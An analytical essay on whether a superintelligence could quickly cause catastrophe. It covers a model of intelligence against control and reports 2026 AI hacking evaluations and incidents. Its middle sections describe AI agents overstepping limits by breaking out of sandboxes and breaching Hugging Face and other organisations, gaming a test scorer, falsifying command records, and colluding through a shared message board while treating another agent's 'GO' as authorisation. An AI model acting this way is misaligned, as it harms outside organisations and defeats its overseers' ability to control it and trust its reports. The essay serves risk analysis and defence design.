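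Control appears in every term, so doubling it always doubles the total. Luuk built in that result when he chose the formula, so the formula isn't evidence that control matters most. He calls it an accounting device rather than a calibrated law, and supports it with examples. In one of them, Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and two thousand years of measurements.

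### Six conditions and three routes

Luuk breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions. "Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" means over months or years.

- T1: Somebody creates a superintelligent system.
- T2: It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe (T2a), or it doesn't (T2b).
- T3: If it doesn't, it acquires the missing knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
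- T4: It turns its knowledge into control over something catastrophic quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- T5: Enough knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe.
- T6: It misuses that ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold, along with either T2a or T3a. Luuk concentrates on T3 and T4, and assumes for the sake of argument that the system exists and will misuse its abilities at once. His conditions are sufficient for a catastrophe but not necessary, since disasters can also happen slowly or by accident. Even if he is completely right, gradual dependence on AI remains just as dangerous.

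Under these conditions, there are three routes to catastrophe. In the first, "disaster waiting to happen", something that could cause a catastrophe already exists, and the system only has to get past the narrow authorisation protecting it. In the second, every decisive step can happen on computers, so the system can learn and gain control quickly. In the third, the system has to invent something physical, such as a new material or organism, and test whether it works.

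Luuk's case is strongest on the third route. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after manufacture and trials. More intelligence could hardly have saved much time on the design. Running many experiments at once helps only to a point, because each culture still takes as long to grow. But an attacker can skip the trials that protect patients, and so may face a much shorter delay than drug companies do.

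A superintelligence might also reason its way to an answer without testing it. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but counted it as knowledge only after detecting it in 2012. But someone willing to risk failure could act without that confirmation. In August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb of a design it had never tested as a whole, because its physicists trusted their calculations and measurements of the parts. Still, producing the uranium took huge factories and tens of thousands of workers, which fits Luuk's view that physical work sets the pace.

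A superintelligence built today might not need to discover anything new to cause a catastrophe, because combining what people have already published may be enough. Luuk answers that essential details are often missing, unreliable or known only to people who have done the work. But he accepts that if existing knowledge is enough, the question moves from T3 to T4, where permission is the only remaining obstacle. The amount of knowledge required also depends on the machine, since operating it may take anything from pressing one button to performing hundreds of operations in exactly the right order.

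### How much time does better judgement save?

Luuk also tries to put a limit on how much faster a more intelligent agent can make discoveries. Imagine a list of candidate ideas, of which a share r would work. An agent picks the best idea on the list with probability b, and otherwise picks at random, which still succeeds a fraction r of the time. Its chance of a productive pick is therefore b + (1 − b)r. Testing an idea takes the same time whoever picked it, so the speed-up from higher intelligence is the ratio of the two agents' chances:

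M = [b_high + (1 − b_high)r] / [b_low + (1 − b_low)r]

If one idea in ten on a list would work, a superintelligent agent with b = 0.9 picks a productive idea with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and an ordinary agent with b = 0.1 does so with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The superintelligent agent therefore reaches its next success about 4.8 times as fast. If half the ideas would work, it is only about 1.7 times as fast, because careless picks often succeed too. As the share of ideas that would work approaches zero, the ratio approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

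The limit of 9 depends on giving the ordinary agent a score of 0.1. If people score 0.001 on the hardest problems, the limit is 900. Nobody has measured b for a person or an AI system, so we can't use the formula to work out how far ahead of people a superintelligence would be. A perfect score also means only that the agent always picks the best idea on the list. The formula doesn't cover a system that thinks of ideas nobody had listed, or that invents an instrument which makes every later test faster. Luuk acknowledges the second possibility and calls the fixed testing time his model's "strongest structural commitment". He adds that building and checking the instrument would also take time.

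### The simulation

Luuk then ran a simulation in which agents search through 100 hypotheses, which are mixed with a much larger number of duds in most scenarios. The agents can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. He put agents with five levels of intelligence through six scenarios, 100 times each, and recorded how long they took to make every gain they could find.

A digital test takes one unit of time, and a physical test takes 100. In two scenarios, Luuk added ten chokepoints. Each takes 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital case and five times as long in the physical one.

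| Scenario | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (b = 1) | Speed-up, superintelligent over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge already available, many duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
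| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

This is one author's model, not a measurement of real systems, and some of its results follow directly from Luuk's assumptions. The perfect chooser needs about 902 units in the physical domain and 9.4 in the digital one. That gap of about 96 times mostly reflects his assumption that physical tests are 100 times slower. The superintelligent agent had a much bigger lead over agents weaker than the ordinary one, and was up to 82 times as fast as an agent that picked almost entirely at random.

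In the first two rows, adding duds raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary agent slows down. The superintelligent agent's time barely changes, from about 12 units to 13. Luuk concludes that a large advantage from intelligence doesn't by itself make anything happen soon. That advantage appears when most ideas are wrong, and finding out which ones are wrong takes time in the physical world. Anyone who predicts a fast catastrophe through physical invention has to explain how the system would get through the remaining tests.

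The chokepoints cut the superintelligent agent's digital speed-up over the ordinary agent from 8.6 to 2.8. They add about 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and about 56 to the ordinary agent's. The speed-up falls because the superintelligent agent's time was much shorter to begin with, so a similar delay increases it by a larger proportion. Even with the chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finishes sooner than the ordinary agent does without them.

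The results also don't fit the title of Luuk's paper well. In the digital scenario, chokepoints make the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long, while reducing its intelligence to 0.1 would make it take 8.6 times as long. In the physical scenario, the figures are 1.9 and 8.9. Luuk admits that limiting intelligence causes large delays, but prefers limits on control for other reasons, which are reasonable but don't come from the simulation. A running system might improve itself faster than its operators could weaken it. Developers also don't want less useful products, and if one of them held back, another could build the more capable system.

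### When trials are fast and people can say yes

Digital trials can take a fraction of a second, so a system might test and discard thousands of ideas in an afternoon. Luuk concedes that this makes T3a plausible on the digital route. He also accepts that his proposed safeguards can't stop a system that gets round them before anyone reacts and then acts immediately, for example through automatic money transfers or a stolen cloud password. His remedy is to "put physics in the loop", for instance by requiring somebody to turn a physical key.

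The game of Go shows how fast digital learning can be. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, about 19 a second, and became stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It could do this because it had the complete rules of Go and could lose any number of games without consequence. A system trying to break into a bank has no complete copy of the bank to practise on. It can practise on software it can obtain, but trials on the bank's own computers may set off alarms. The risk from fast digital learning is therefore greatest where a system can practise in private.

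Luuk argues that a superintelligence couldn't take over a system just by finding a flaw in it. It would also need the information and permissions to exploit the flaw, and it would have to act before the defenders did. Whether it could do all this depends on the particular power station or bank, so defining superintelligence as clever enough doesn't settle the question. Luuk is answering the view that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence would find it. If that is true, he says, restricting control is futile and only alignment can help.

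A person who controls a chokepoint can refuse a request or be persuaded to approve it early. The model leaves this out and treats every chokepoint as a fixed delay. Luuk argues that persuading one employee is not enough if the organisation also requires a second person's approval and checks identities through a separate channel. Suppose a system contacts 1,000 companies and has a 10% chance of persuading any one employee. It gets into about 100 companies if one employee can grant the access, but only about ten if two must agree independently.

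Ten would be plenty if the system could use any company, but not if it needed one particular power station. The calculation also assumes that the second employee checks before signing, when many sign because the first signature is already there. Luuk recognises a larger weakness, that companies have commercial reasons to give AI systems wide permissions and remove approvals that slow them down. A superintelligence may not have to persuade anybody if the company has already removed the approval it would have needed. Rules that require companies to keep these approvals would face the same commercial pressure.

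### Would ability explode in the first place?

Luuk takes T1 for granted, but the philosopher David Thorstad doubts one of the main arguments for it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that self-improving systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and concludes that its defenders haven't adequately supported their assumptions about growth.

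Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom shows how much depends on those assumptions. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as effort divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to further improvement. According to the EA Forum's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom used past progress in hardware and software to suggest a case in which ability doubles every 18 months. If human effort stays constant, resistance must then halve every time ability doubles.

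If the system takes over the work, effort doubles with ability too, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from a pace of one doubling every 18 months, the first would take about 13 months and the next about six and a half. After about 26 months the formula gives infinite ability, at which point it no longer describes anything real. But if resistance doubles whenever ability doubles, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Whether self-improvement produces an explosion or a slowdown therefore depends on how resistance is assumed to change as ability grows.

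Thorstad thinks the evidence favours rising resistance. He argues that computing power has grown far faster over the past fifty years than the intelligence people have got out of it. Research in general has also become harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

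Chips kept getting denser, however, because companies hired the extra researchers this required. If AI systems can do research and their owners can make millions of copies, research effort might grow fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty. "Orders of magnitude more intelligent" is also hard to test, because intelligence has no agreed unit. The same progress can look slow when measured by exam marks, which stop at 100%, and fast when measured by the length of the tasks a system can finish. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to ask for better evidence of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that one can't happen.

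A system could also become very capable without improving itself. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute's co-founder Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement was only one part of a wider question about how ability grows with resources and further work. He pointed to Go, where progress was rapid without anything resembling a self-improving "seed AI". This answers critics who think everything depends on recursive self-improvement. Go is also a purely digital problem, so it falls under Luuk's exception.

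Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further than Thorstad. He calls the whole idea of AGI an illusion in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. An earlier version blamed the fear of extinction on three fallacies, which the Internet Governance Project's *did agi write this paper* (2024) lists: that a machine can have a general intelligence like a person's, that machines have human goals and a desire to survive, and that superior powers of calculation would bring power over the world.

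Mueller's first two objections are weaker than he hopes. Sotala's argument about crucial capabilities doesn't require a general, humanlike mind, and Russell's coffee robot would resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death. Mueller's third objection is much stronger, and is essentially Luuk's point that calculation alone doesn't give a system access to anything.

### Capability and power

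The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this point. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. In a guide published that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better language model still can't make a hospital change its procedures.

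Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does most of its good and harm after people deploy it, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. Adoption can be slow even when the technology is ready. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, and nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Rapid progress in capability, including better test scores in 2026, is therefore compatible with their view.

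This explains why a useful system may take years to transform an economy, but it explains less about a hostile one, which doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that people can keep AI under control without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. Their claim depends on organisations maintaining the barriers that Luuk expects commercial pressure to wear away.

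Some of their more specific judgements already look doubtful. In 2025 they thought the field was far from recursive self-improvement, but a year later OpenAI claimed to have an automated research intern, although people still set its priorities. They say that self-improvement isn't central to their case, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it.

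They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues counts somewhat against this, since AI beat the professional fundraisers and the donors gave up real money. But donors could give at most £1, and those who wanted to help children may not have acted against their self-interest.

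The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also separates intelligence from power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, he notes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A reader replied that intelligence can still contribute strongly to power, even though traits such as charisma and a taste for risk also help people gain it.

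Patel doesn't conclude that people will stay in charge, because he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, without any single AI outthinking the whole world. He points out that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Chokepoints would offer little protection against such firms, because their owners would have granted the permissions themselves.

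## What have AI systems done so far with access to real networks?

In 2026, AI agents taking tests of their hacking ability broke into the computers of at least four outside organisations, although nobody had asked them to. The known damage was tiny compared with NotPetya's, but these cases are the first direct evidence of what capable agents do when they reach networks that people meant to keep them out of.

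Most tests measure something else, which is whether a model can carry out an attack when people ask for one.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with a foothold inside the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover in April 2026. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added newer results in May.

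| Model | Reported | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three takeovers and six could be luck. GPT-5.5 had completed two takeovers in AISI's first test of it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The average number of steps is probably a steadier measure, and in April it was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6.

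The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had come close to finishing the whole simulation by July, with Sol ahead. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, putting open models roughly seven months behind the leaders.

AISI has a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in which the model attacks an industrial control system in seven steps. Of these tests, it comes closest to operating machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computing rather than the industrial part. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts.

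These networks are easy targets because they have no staff watching for intruders and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI said it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The results may also understate what a well-funded attacker could do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two simulations, compared seven models and found that multiplying the computing budget brought a similar gain in performance each time, with no sign of levelling off.

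Tests on real products partly address the complaint about easy targets. The security firm Irregular tested models on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did no better on the easy tasks than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are probably rough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) goes further, claiming that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI is describing its own product, but companies don't usually call their products dangerous without some reason to believe it.

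### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September 2026, AISI reported the results of a test of whether Astra would attack people it had no instructions to attack. The test was entirely simulated, including the volunteers who maintain open-source software. AISI used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber-misuse filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, against targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026).

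Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also describes a simulation in which Astra, the newer model, did better than Sol. Astra produced 34 serious warnings in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of the 34 cases, it took a service's login credential and used it to read workplace messages. The rates range from nearly a third of runs in the other simulation to about one warning per 1,600 tasks in this one. A single figure for how often a model oversteps therefore means little unless we know what the model was doing and which safeguards were on.

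AISI had already seen the same kind of behaviour outside a simulation. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models and gave them access to the live internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the 44 runs by the other five models.

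In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer still refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind, so the ten runs were not independent.

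The set-up encouraged this in several ways. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI couldn't establish whether the main agent knew it was dealing with real people. The main source is still AISI's own account. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests but said it intended to have METR review the case.

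The agent needed the maintainer's approval to proceed and failed to get it, even with several fake identities. Hackenburg and colleagues had shown that AI can shift opinions better than skilled people can, but here the agent had to persuade someone whose job included checking. AISI was less reassured, because the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on somebody being alert.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

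In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for a large part of the industry. The main accounts are a technical report by OpenAI, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

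The trouble began two months earlier, on 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online, but the agent had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and attacked an internal service that supplied software packages to all the agents, but the attack failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in the same service, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, using the service as a message board even though OpenAI had intended them to work alone. By 26 May, some of them had also reached the internet.

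OpenAI staff noticed parts of this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which agents were using the board and had got further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. By 4 July, the agents' traffic had crashed the package service. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its security response did not yet know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Axios reported this failure under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

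On 8 July an agent with an unsolvable task started a new board. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face that users had accidentally made public. The next day, agents used these and some previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on the company's servers. Around 700 agents joined in. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

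The agents had run code on 41 of the company's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories, collected passwords and keys for several internal services, and copied some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company's investigators later recovered about 17,600 separate actions over four and a half days. That is an average of one every 22 seconds.

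Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. It found out only because the agents had gone back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster and set off an alarm on 19 July.

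Some of the agents involved on 19 July ran on a different model. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents' work could therefore be useful to others even after those agents had stopped running. Karnofsky's imagined population of copies had to keep itself running, but a group of agents can apparently continue to some extent through its notes.

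### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that within four hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag properly. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

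OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening, so the attack gained them nothing.

Many of the agents could not have passed honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the incident. The main model, an internal one that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, rarely gave up. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

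Besides sharing tips, the agents organized work among themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Some recruited agents that had little computing budget left, persuading them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest. This is some evidence against the objection that copies of a model might not work together. But agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and some crashed their own machines.

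The agents also learned to falsify records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small and easy to spot. The agents' stated purpose was to trick the scorer, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but a false record can still mislead anyone who relies on it.

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% took part. A few refused, one of them calling the attack "clearly unethical", and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company. When a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, so requiring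 a second approval offers little protection if any other agent can give it.

Some of this follows from Omohundro's argument. Agents whose only assigned goal was to pass a test gathered passwords, access and computing power because these would help with almost any way of passing it. OpenAI noted that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might help the group. But the accounts describe no plan to take power over people, and a system seeking lasting power would presumably not have started a conflict over a test score. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

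The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and agreed the questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to the narrow dates. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

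### How good were the defences?

OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that its standard instructions and controls for ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after improving the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

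Some defences were in place but failed. OpenAI had tested the barrier meant to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents got through it using previously unknown flaws. An alarm went off in June, and people decided to let the test continue. Better monitoring would have produced more alarms, but someone would still have had to act on them.

According to OpenAI, the agents showed that they could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is evidence that AI has beaten more than toy networks. Hugging Face, a real technology company, caught the intruders with its own AI-assisted monitoring. But they arrived over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. Hugging Face also has to process files that strangers upload, which gives intruders an opening that a power station need not offer. None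 of the accounts describes agents moving large sums of money or taking control of machinery.

Hugging Face's staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse logs of the attack on the company, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then used GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that would normally have taken days.

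### Other incidents

Anthropic looked for similar cases and disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

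OpenAI's problems continued after the Hugging Face incident. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer, which is far short of controlling them. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. The act was minor, but it came after two months of work on stronger barriers.

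People have also deliberately used AI for cyberattacks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described how a group that it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude's output included false claims of success, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check it.

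| Date | System | Access | Effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude, under human direction | About 30 organisations targeted | A few breached | Anthropic |
| April to July 2026 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Real networks, through errors in test set-up | Three organisations breached | Anthropic |
| May to July 2026 | Internal OpenAI models | OpenAI's research network | A service crashed; agents controlled a cluster | OpenAI |
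| 8 to 13 July 2026 | Internal OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face's servers | Code, credentials and limited data taken | OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face |
| 25 to 28 July 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Live internet, by design | 19 unsanctioned actions; no harm found | AISI |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI agents | American government websites | Sites probed | Associated Press |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI agent in training | An outside chatbot | OpenAI stopped the training run | Press Trust of India |

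The list is probably incomplete. Most of these cases became public because a developer or tester found and chose to disclose them, and OpenAI took more than two months to understand what its own agents were doing. AISI has been rechecking its old tests for behaviour it may have missed.

One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Carlsmith had similarly expected more capable systems to give fewer warnings. The investigators could work out what these agents were trying to do largely because the agents wrote down their reasoning. Even the agents that falsified their commands made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning.

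## Can access be restricted in advance or cut off afterwards?

Security engineers have spent decades limiting what programs and employees can do, and most of their methods would also work on AI agents. Nobody has yet had to remove a hostile AI system from computers around the world, and the limited research on how to do it is discouraging.

### Restrictions before anything goes wrong

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to plan its pumping. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions its job requires, so it can read the tank levels but not the staff's email. The company can keep the equipment that adds chlorine on a separate network that the office computers can't reach. It can require an engineer to check any request to change the dose by phone before approving it. It can also fit a lock that allows changes only when somebody at the pumping station turns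 a key, and delay each change by an hour so staff have time to cancel it.

All of these safeguards can fail. Companies forget to remove old permissions. People carry files between separate networks, which is how Stuxnet reached an Iranian plant whose control system had no internet connection. A delay is useless if nobody reviews the pending actions. But an agent that persuades an engineer to approve a change still needs somebody else to authorize it, unless the company has given both jobs to the same person.

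Delays can also protect against persuasion. Banks began fitting time locks to their vaults in the 1870s because robbers were kidnapping the employee who knew the combination. A manager can't open a time-locked vault before the set hour, even if someone has threatened or persuaded him.

Luuk wants governments to require audits of the "action surface" of any AI system with access to infrastructure, which is everything the system is able and allowed to do. At the water company, an audit might find that the agent can still change pump settings through an account set up for a test. Luuk would also require separate people and a hardware device to approve the most critical actions. Developers would keep their models in an advisory mode by default, recommending actions for people to carry out. Utilities would put delays and staged approvals back into critical digital processes.

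An audit can list the permissions a company has granted, but an agent may acquire others, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Luuk therefore also wants operators to limit and monitor how AI systems probe their surroundings, and to divide up critical information so that no system can look up all of it. His physical step is the hardest of these measures for software to bypass, because a person has to turn a key. It gives no protection, though, if that person follows every on-screen instruction to turn it.

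Another approach is to protect the targets instead of confining the system. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also stop one obeying a rogue state or a company trying to take over. Confining one misaligned system would do nothing about those dangers. However, hardening has to succeed at every important bank and power station, whereas confinement has to succeed only where the system runs.

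### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for requiring a human decision. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

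The understanding has since become broader and vaguer. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua said more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

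VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 statement covered much less, but both governments put it in writing.

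Nuclear powers have been reluctant to go further. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

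Human control also depends on what the human believes. In September 1983 a Soviet computer reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed nothing. An AI system that could falsify both the warning and the radar data would largely determine such a decision, even if a person still made it.

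### The pressure to grant more access

Companies have less reason than nuclear powers to accept delays. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) classified more than 1,000 finance-related interfaces through which AI agents can use outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new interfaces let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading or analysing data. The institute looked only at public listings and didn't check that the tools worked as advertised, so the trend is better evidence of what developers offer than of what banks use.

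The time needed for human approval depends on how many actions require it. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each, the checking takes more than eight hours, which is a full-time job. If only ten actions a day need approval, it takes five minutes. Strict approval is therefore practical if a company can tell which few actions are dangerous. This is fairly easy for actions involving chlorine but much harder for email, where a series of harmless-looking messages can add up to a fraud.

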